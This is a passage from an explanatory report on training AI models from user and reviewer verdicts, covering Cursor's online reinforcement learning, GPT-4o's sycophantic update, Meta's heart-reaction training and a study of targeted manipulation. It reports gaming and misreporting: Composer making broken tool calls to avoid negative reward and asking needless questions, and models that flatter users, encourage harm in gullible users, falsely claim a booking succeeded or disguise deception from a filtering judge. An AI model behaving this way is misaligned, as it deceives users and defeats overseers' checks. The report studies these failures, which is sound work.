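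| The code follows the project's conventions | A language model grades it against written instructions |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so a solution that misses only non-blockers is a little like a qualified acceptance. In the warning task, one blocker requires the solution to use the new function for every line of a message. Opus 4.8's version doesn't do this, so it scores zero even though it prints the right text.

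Lu and colleagues describe several checks on FrontierCode's criteria. Each task's author plays a lazy programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Devin also looks for loopholes. The author must also write four solutions of different quality to show that the scores spread out sensibly, and other engineers review the task. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate (wrong solutions that pass) 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

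Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

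The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its work that maintainers would merge. Failed solutions score zero and successful ones can score less than 100%, so the share that clears every blocker is at least 49.1%, and could be 55% or 60%.

In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the merged code, and that in one case an agent found a security vulnerability. FrontierCode therefore applies a stricter standard than maintainers usually do. This is sensible for a test, but it makes "would a maintainer merge this?" a loose description of what FrontierCode measures.

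Each task also reflects the standards of its own author and reviewers. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might well choose different blockers. The most direct check would be a blind review of a sample of solutions by maintainers who didn't write the criteria. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this makes that check harder for outsiders to run. Its own models also compete in the ranking. In the earlier version, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes it, the agent works alone from a single issue, so the test doesn't measure how well an agent responds when a maintainer sends its work back.

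### Reverts and surviving code

Developers sometimes undo a mistaken merge with a revert, a new change that cancels the old one and leaves both in the project's history, much like the accountant's record 140 in the refund example. Reverts are thus a delayed check on acceptances. They can't reveal wrong rejections, because unmerged code is never used in the project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks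 after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality held steady, because a revert requires somebody to notice the fault. As with approval rates, the share of reverts can stay level while faults become more common, if busy developers catch fewer of them. Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change. He and colleagues add that fast growth in new requests dilutes the share of reverts, and that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

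Another delayed check is whether merged code survives. He and colleagues cite research in which agents' code "churns" more than human code, meaning that developers later change or replace more of it. They also cite an experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. Survival is an ambiguous signal, though a tempting one to train models on. Good code disappears when a company drops a feature, and bad code can last for years because developers avoid changing it.

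### More requests than reviewers can read

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
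| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all requests had a human approval without comment, both before and after. The record of such an approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the code carefully or only glanced at the title. The company's merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, so a manager who watched merges alone would have missed most of the change in how people reviewed the code.

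Other teams report similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted requests as they had on all requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on requests with no sign of AI use. Overload may also be affecting reviews of human work, though some of those requests probably contained undetected AI-written code.

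A falling number of comments doesn't prove that reviewers miss more faults. A company could check by linking every revert to the request it undoes, then comparing how often changes are reverted after a review with comments, an approval without comments, or no human review. Reviewers probably comment more on risky changes, so a fair comparison would also need full reviews of some ordinary requests chosen at random.

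## Cursor's training on accepted and rejected suggestions

A maintainer may take days to decide on a pull request. Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, judge many suggestions within seconds, and the company has trained models on those verdicts several times a day. (The editor became Grok Build in November 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but the company's accounts of its training use the old name.)

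The simplest example is Tab, Cursor's autocomplete. When a user types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change to the code, and the editor may show it as a suggestion. The user presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on working. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Each user response records a verdict on one exact suggestion, but not the reason for it. The software often has to infer a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method. The imitation records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone.

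### A reward with a threshold

Bad suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the user wants to type next. Cursor therefore wanted Tab to suggest nothing when the user was unlikely to accept. A reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for everything else wouldn't train Tab to do this, because making a suggestion would never score lower than making none.

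Suppose the team wants a suggestion to appear only if the user's chance of accepting it is at least *t*. It can give a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion, −*t* for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion is worth on average

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

This is positive when *p* is above the threshold and negative when it is below. In the example that Jackson and colleagues give, *t* is 0.25, so an acceptance earns 0.75 and a rejection costs 0.25:

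| Chance of acceptance | From acceptances | From rejections | Average reward | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.60 × −0.25 = −0.15 | 0.15 | Show it |
| 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.90 × −0.25 = −0.225 | −0.15 | Stay silent |

At this threshold, one acceptance offsets three rejections. The threshold is the minimum chance of acceptance for a suggestion to be shown, so the overall accept rate should be higher. If suggestions' chances of acceptance were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing only those above 25% would give an accept rate of 62.5%.

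Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Without an adjustment like this, ten accepted one-line suggestions would receive ten times the reward of one accepted ten-line suggestion.

Wrongly inferred rejections shift the threshold for showing a suggestion. Suppose 27% of users would accept a certain suggestion, but a tenth of that 27% get distracted and the software logs them as rejecting it. The recorded acceptance rate is then 24.3%, and Tab learns to withhold a suggestion that it should show.

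GitHub Copilot, an older coding assistant, used a separate small model to filter out unwanted suggestions, according to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. The model used 11 features, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, to score each situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A filter like this can only hide suggestions, whereas Cursor's training can also change what Tab suggests.

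### How a verdict changes the model

A language model gives each possible output a probability and usually picks one at random in proportion. Policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning, use this randomness to try out different actions, and make each one more or less likely depending on whether its reward is positive or negative. The "policy" is the model's rule for choosing actions. In symbols:

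∇*J*(θ) = average of [ *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*; θ) ]

θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and *J* is its average reward. The situation *s* is the user's code, *a* is the action, *R* is the reward, and π is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. The symbol ∇ means the direction of change in θ that raises the quantity after it fastest. For the same suggestion, an acceptance worth 0.75 therefore pushes the model three times as hard as a rejection worth −0.25, and in the opposite direction.

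Tab's reward comes directly from users. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the more common method, in which a second model scores the outputs in place of people.

Tab learns slowly in situations where it rarely makes suggestions. Suppose it shows a suggestion with probability *q* and otherwise shows nothing. On average, training pushes the log-odds of showing it by *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − *t*). With *q* at 0.50 and *p* at 0.10, this is about −0.04, a small push towards silence. When *q* is close to zero, the push is close to zero too, whatever the value of *p*. Tab then collects almost no acceptances or rejections, so training is slow to correct it if users would now welcome a suggestion.

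The formula works only for actions by the current model. Suppose Tab often suggests an outdated function, users reject it, and an update makes that suggestion rare. Training again on the same verdicts would keep discouraging the old function, but few of those verdicts would cover what Tab now suggests instead. Cursor therefore has to release the updated model and collect new responses before the next training step. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, each cycle would cover about 25 to 33 million requests. The records must also identify the model version, or late verdicts on the old model will be mixed with those on the new one.

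### Fewer suggestions, better accepted

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor gives only these relative changes, so the table assumes that users accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected | 70 | 49 |

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), whatever the original accept rate was, so users mainly got fewer interruptions. Dropping only suggestions that nobody would have accepted would have raised the accept rate by 27% (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27), slightly less than the actual increase, so the remaining suggestions probably became slightly better, or at least easier to accept, for instance because they were shorter.

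These figures don't measure whether the code worked. A user may press Tab to save typing and then correct half of the line, or accept a plausible mistake. Still, acceptance seems related to a model's ability. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's commentary on Cursor's statistics, reports that more expensive models had higher acceptance rates, though users may also trust a model more because it costs more.

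Acceptance also depends on the developer's experience. Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. The same suggestion can therefore earn different rewards from different developers, and a model trained on the average of their decisions will suit the developers who use it most.

### From autocomplete to an agent

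Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for coding agents, which can read files, run commands and change code in many places. In the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they wanted real users because the simulated projects usually used to train coding models reproduce the computer well but not the person who directs the work.

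Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs automated tests. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

One of the tests is CursorBench, a collection of tasks that Cursor takes from its own engineers' sessions. In July 2026, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its code had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a later model, and had given it an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench.

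The tests may also miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers a test score by 0.2 points, and the team reacts only to drops of a full point from the previous version. After 20 updates, or about four days, the score would be four points lower without triggering a response. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

To see whether training had helped, Cursor ran an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and others get the new one:

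| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits persist in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are small improvements. If they are relative changes, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups from users would fall to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error, and the shorter wait may itself have made users happier.

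In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe similar measures for testing changes to the software around the model. "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed periods. A language model also reads users' replies and judges whether the users were satisfied. The agent probably failed if a user pastes in an error message. It probably succeeded if the user moves on to the next feature, although the user may not have found the error yet.

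### Broken tool calls

Agents act through tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format for other software to do something, such as open a file. If the model gets the format wrong, the call fails. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, and its model, Composer, then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues write that the model did this "deliberately", but the training method can explain it without any intention. Suppose a successful task earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns −1, and Composer succeeds at 20% of a certain kind of hard task:

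1. Composer makes a valid call and attempts the task. The average reward is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, so training makes valid calls on these tasks less likely.
2. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so other outputs become more likely, including broken calls.
3. When Composer makes a broken call, Cursor drops the example, and nothing pushes the probability of broken calls back down.
4. The next version makes more broken calls on hard tasks, and the process repeats.

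Cursor didn't have to reward broken calls for Composer to favor them. A missing record had the same effect as a reward of zero, which was better than the −0.6 for trying. Tab also gets zero when it makes no suggestion, but this is appropriate because nobody asked for one, whereas Composer's users had asked for the work.

The missing records would also make the agent look better. Suppose users give Composer 100 easy tasks, of which it completes 90% when it tries, and 100 hard ones:

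| | It tries every task | It breaks the call on 80 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the records | 200 | 120 |
| Successes | 90 + 20 = 110 | 90 + 4 = 94 |
| Success rate in the records | 55% | 78% |
| Success rate for all 200 tasks | 55% | 47% |

Airflow's retries can distort approval figures in the same way, by erasing the drafts that people rejected.

Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would receive −1, so trying would be the better choice. But a call can also fail because an outside service is down, and penalising the model for that would discourage good calls. The typed error codes that Heule and Katz describe could be used to separate these cases. For example, InvalidArguments covers mistakes by the model and ProviderError covers outages at suppliers.

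### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer could be penalized for a bad edit but not for a response without one, and it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

With the same rewards of 1 and −1, an edit with a 40% chance of success earns −0.2 on average, so the model does better by asking a question, which earns zero. The edit may still be risky after the user answers, in which case asking another question is again better than trying the edit. Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses". Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, but it hasn't published the new formula.

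A blanket penalty for questions would be a mistake, because some requests really are unclear. One possible rule is to score the finished task and subtract a small cost, say 0.1, for each question:

| Request | Edit at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear: the answer raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% | −0.2 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Clear but difficult: the chance stays at 40% | −0.2 | −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 |

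Under this rule, the model does better by asking only when the answer helps. The records must link the question, the reply and the later edit to a single task, as the task number does in the refund example. If the store treats each response as a separate task, it can't show whether a question was useful.

### Errors that users don't notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want the work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

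This is partly convincing. Users can see that a tool call has failed or that an agent keeps asking pointless questions. Cursor also found that a later version, Composer 2.5, exploited artificial training tasks that required it to rebuild deleted features. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, which the tests alone wouldn't have revealed. But Cursor caught the needless questions by watching the editing rate. Users may well have been annoyed, yet the reward still favoured questions. A complaint can correct the training only if it is recorded and affects the reward.

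The argument is much weaker for errors that users miss. If users never reject sound work, the rejection rate is the error rate multiplied by the reviewer sensitivity, *r* = *es*. Training that lowers *r* can succeed by making errors rarer or by making them harder to see. Take two invented models, and assume that users catch every obvious fault but only 39% of silent ones, the share that programmers fixed in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues:

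| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results per 100 tasks | 10, all obvious | 20, all silent |
| Faults that users reject | 10 | 8 |
| Faults that users accept | 0 | 12 |

A reward based on rejections would favour model B, which makes twice as many mistakes. Cursor hasn't reported such a case, but its A/B measures couldn't rule one out, because users can keep faulty code and be satisfied with it. Rewarding user satisfaction can also encourage flattery, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

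Some damage appears too late to affect the reward, since Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted Cursor, found more warnings from code-checking programs and more complex code, and identifies these changes as a major cause of slower work in the long term. The study covers Cursor as a whole and predates Composer's real-time training, so it can't show what that training did, but it describes damage that a user would hardly notice in the first hour. Cursor reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became the default, but that figure measures volume and wouldn't reflect this damage either.

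As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of one edit. That should help with the question problem. To find hidden faults, Cursor would still need independent checks on a random sample of accepted edits from each version.

### Training on stored verdicts

Few organisations have enough users to release and retrain a model every few hours. A shop with 400 verdicts on refund drafts needs a method that learns from stored records. Several such methods, including the well-known direct preference optimisation (2023), learn from pairs of answers to the same request, where one answer is better than the other. But a reviewer who accepts or rejects a single draft doesn't create a pair.

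Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method from 2024, needs only separate outputs with good or bad labels. For each output, it compares the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give it. Let *d* be the logarithm of the new probability divided by the original one, and *z* a reference point based on how far the model has moved overall. The value of an example is

σ(β(*d* − *z*)) if the reviewer accepted the output, and σ(β(*z* − *d*)) if the reviewer rejected it

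The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly it rises. Training increases the total value by making accepted outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely. With β at 1 and *z* at 0, doubling the probability of an accepted draft gives a value of 0.67, and multiplying it by ten gives 0.91. Because the gains shrink, there is less pressure to keep changing the probability of any one example.

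KTO also lets a team weight good and bad examples differently. In the refund example, reviewers accepted 348 drafts and rejected 12, so the shop might give each rejection 29 times the weight of an acceptance. This balances the two groups but also magnifies the effect of mistaken rejections. By the earlier estimate, four of the 12 rejected drafts were sound, so a third of the heavily weighted examples would train the model against sound drafts.

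A qualified verdict can be more useful than either, because the reviewer's edit creates a pair. The request is the same, the draft for $129.99 is the worse answer and the corrected $79.99 is the better one. A team can train on the pair or have the model imitate the corrected version:

| Verdict | What the model can learn from | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | One good example | The reviewer missed a fault |
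| Reject | One bad example, without the right answer | The reviewer objected to something else, or never read it |
| Qualify, with an edit | A worse and a better version | The edit reflects taste, or facts that the agent didn't have |

For instance, if the reviewer doubles a refund because the customer has just phoned about a second parcel, training on the edit could teach the agent to double refunds without evidence. A goodwill credit could cause a similar problem. The shop should leave out such edits or add the missing information to the request before training. A reason code would help the shop find these edits.

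### Learning from comments and conversations

A reward for a whole run gives little information about one bad step. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, including one to a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message, carries on and finishes the task, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added feedback on individual steps. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a mistaken tool call. The team inserts a hint listing the available tools just before the call, which lowers the probability the model gives the wrong tool and raises the probability it gives a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that step only.

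Cursor writes these hints for behaviour it wants to change and doesn't say that they come from users, but a reviewer's comment could serve the same purpose. The shop could insert "Customer paid $79.99, not list price" before the step that calculated the refund, if the record identifies that step, as it can with MLflow's optional span field. The hint must be correct, and the model must be able to use it.

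Ordinary conversations contain many such comments but are harder to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi sorted users' messages into praise and complaints, and also trained models on the feedback. Training on what a complaint said, rather than only on the fact that the user complained, improved answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones. The feedback's usefulness also depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request. This is a reason to store the request with the verdict, and to be cautious about using every complaint in a chat log as training data.

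Cursor's announcements of two more recent models, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, do not mention rewards from users' verdicts, so it is unclear whether Cursor still uses them to train its newest models. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor's own data, including interactions between developers and agents. But the reinforcement learning it describes used difficult problems that engineers had designed, along with ways to verify the solutions. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). For the next month's model, *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

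## ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and the April 2025 update

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They often ask about their own ideas and decisions, and may never find out that an agreeable answer was wrong, whereas Cursor's users can run the code they accept and may soon see an error message. In April 2025, OpenAI added the thumbs ratings to the rewards used to train an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have.

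### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see from early usage that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts, says that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

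The update had passed three kinds of checks:

| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good results, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |

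OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, along with users' choices between two answers and their usage patterns. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers judged the model on something other than these measures, and only they found any hint of the problem.

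OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to change its training and system prompts, and to let more users test models before release. OpenAI went further in its second account, committing to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, rely more on hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates.

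### How much the ratings contributed

OpenAI hasn't said how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

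A new reward can weaken an old one without anybody changing the old one. In this invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.8, while predicted user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8:

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.20 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight exceeds one third. A team that tested a weight of 0.2 would see no problem, but a second change that also favoured flattery could still put the flattering answer ahead.

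Memory may have been such a change. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues later tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using messages from invented users, most of which called for some correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update.

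Chatbots can also become sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies that the developers had published after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Earlier evidence is mixed, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

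Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence against blaming human feedback for sycophancy in general. They are weaker evidence about the April update, because the models had learned from prepared sets of comparisons rather than live ratings. They also can't explain why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the version before it.

### Meta's heart reactions

An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user ratings better, because the researchers changed only the weight given to those ratings. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a message to add a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a small model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3, with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7),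 safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on experts' judgments.

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight of predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score, measured offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
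| Safety violations, measured offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Saying goodbye doesn't make an answer better, but the reward was higher for anything that tended to accompany hearts, whether or not it caused them.

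Cursor's coding agent exploited gaps in its reward in a similar way, by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions. At Meta, training had a wider effect on tone, making answers more cheerful for all users. The number of hearts rose 28%, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Because hearts are rare, that rise amounts to about 280 more per million answers.

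The model that predicted hearts had looked very reliable, because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to get hearts, and predicting hearts accurately doesn't show that hearts measure quality. Han and colleagues found that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

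### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied the more serious risk that a model might treat some users differently because their approval is easier to win. The researchers used other language models to play the users, and repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, with KTO on the resulting thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs.

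In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most rated sound advice highly, but a few "gameable" users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest sound advice.

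If only users with certain traits approve of encouragement, the model can learn to offer it only when those traits appear. Differences in the background notes other than the word "gullible" also produced this result.

Invented figures show why this is the best strategy for winning ratings. Of 1,000 users, 20 are gameable. Sound advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while encouragement pleases 10% and 90%:

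| The chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-ups from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-ups from 20 gameable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 784 | 18 | 802 |

In an A/B test, the third chatbot would seem slightly better than the first (80.2% approval compared with 79.0%).

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was mixing ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. Scores on standard safety tests improved, however, so the model looked safer even though it was still harmful.

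The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an automated judge, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in a travel-booking task it changed the form of the deception. The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. Without the filter, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, but with it the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful.

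Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the problem. When only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the trained model scored the same as the original model, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

The experiment used simulated users, which limits what it can show about real chatbots. Nobody knows how many real users would reward harmful encouragement, and the researchers designed some settings to reward manipulation. They do cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators on factual and coding questions.

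### How training amplifies a small bias

Neither Meta's model nor the simulated therapist needed raters who always preferred bad answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a small preference for agreement can grow in training. In an idealised form of the usual method, the new probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

π_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_old(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(β*r*)

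Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states something false, and the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If every agreeing answer gets a reward one point higher than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^β. The model then agrees 40% of the time when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If corrections get the extra point instead, it agrees 8% of the time when β is 1 and 3% when β is 2. In this simple case, training shifts the model toward whichever kind of answer gets the higher reward, and a larger β shifts it further.

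Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses received the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

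Human comparisons contain some of this bias, but the amount varies with the people and the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of such comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers, the preferred answer was more validating than the alternative in 28% of cases and less validating in 20%, a gap of 8 points. Much of that preference was harmless, because the user's claim was valid. But the gap was 23 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compared answers for a study of diverse values, the same gap was −2 points.

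Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since a user who holds a false belief may mistake agreement for accuracy. If that is right, thumbs ratings are especially vulnerable to it, because they nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Real users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude also give cause for concern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs-ups than average. Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality was rare, appearing in 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. The study is observational, so it can't show that the risky behaviour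 caused the higher ratings.

### Acceptance rates after training

The same problem could affect the shop's refund agent. If the shop trains the agent on reviewers' verdicts, a higher acceptance rate could mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that its mistakes are more convincing. For instance, the agent might learn to add "I checked this against the receipt" to every draft because reviewers had more often accepted drafts that included it.

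In the table below, reviewers never reject sound drafts:

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before training | After training: better work | After training: better persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Faulty drafts rejected | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Faulty drafts accepted | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Before training, the shop measured that reviewers caught 40% of faults. It could try to correct for missed faults by dividing the 2% rejection rate by 0.40, which gives an error rate of 5% in both trained cases. That is right for the first case, but in the second, reviewers catch only 20% of faults, so the true rate is 10%.

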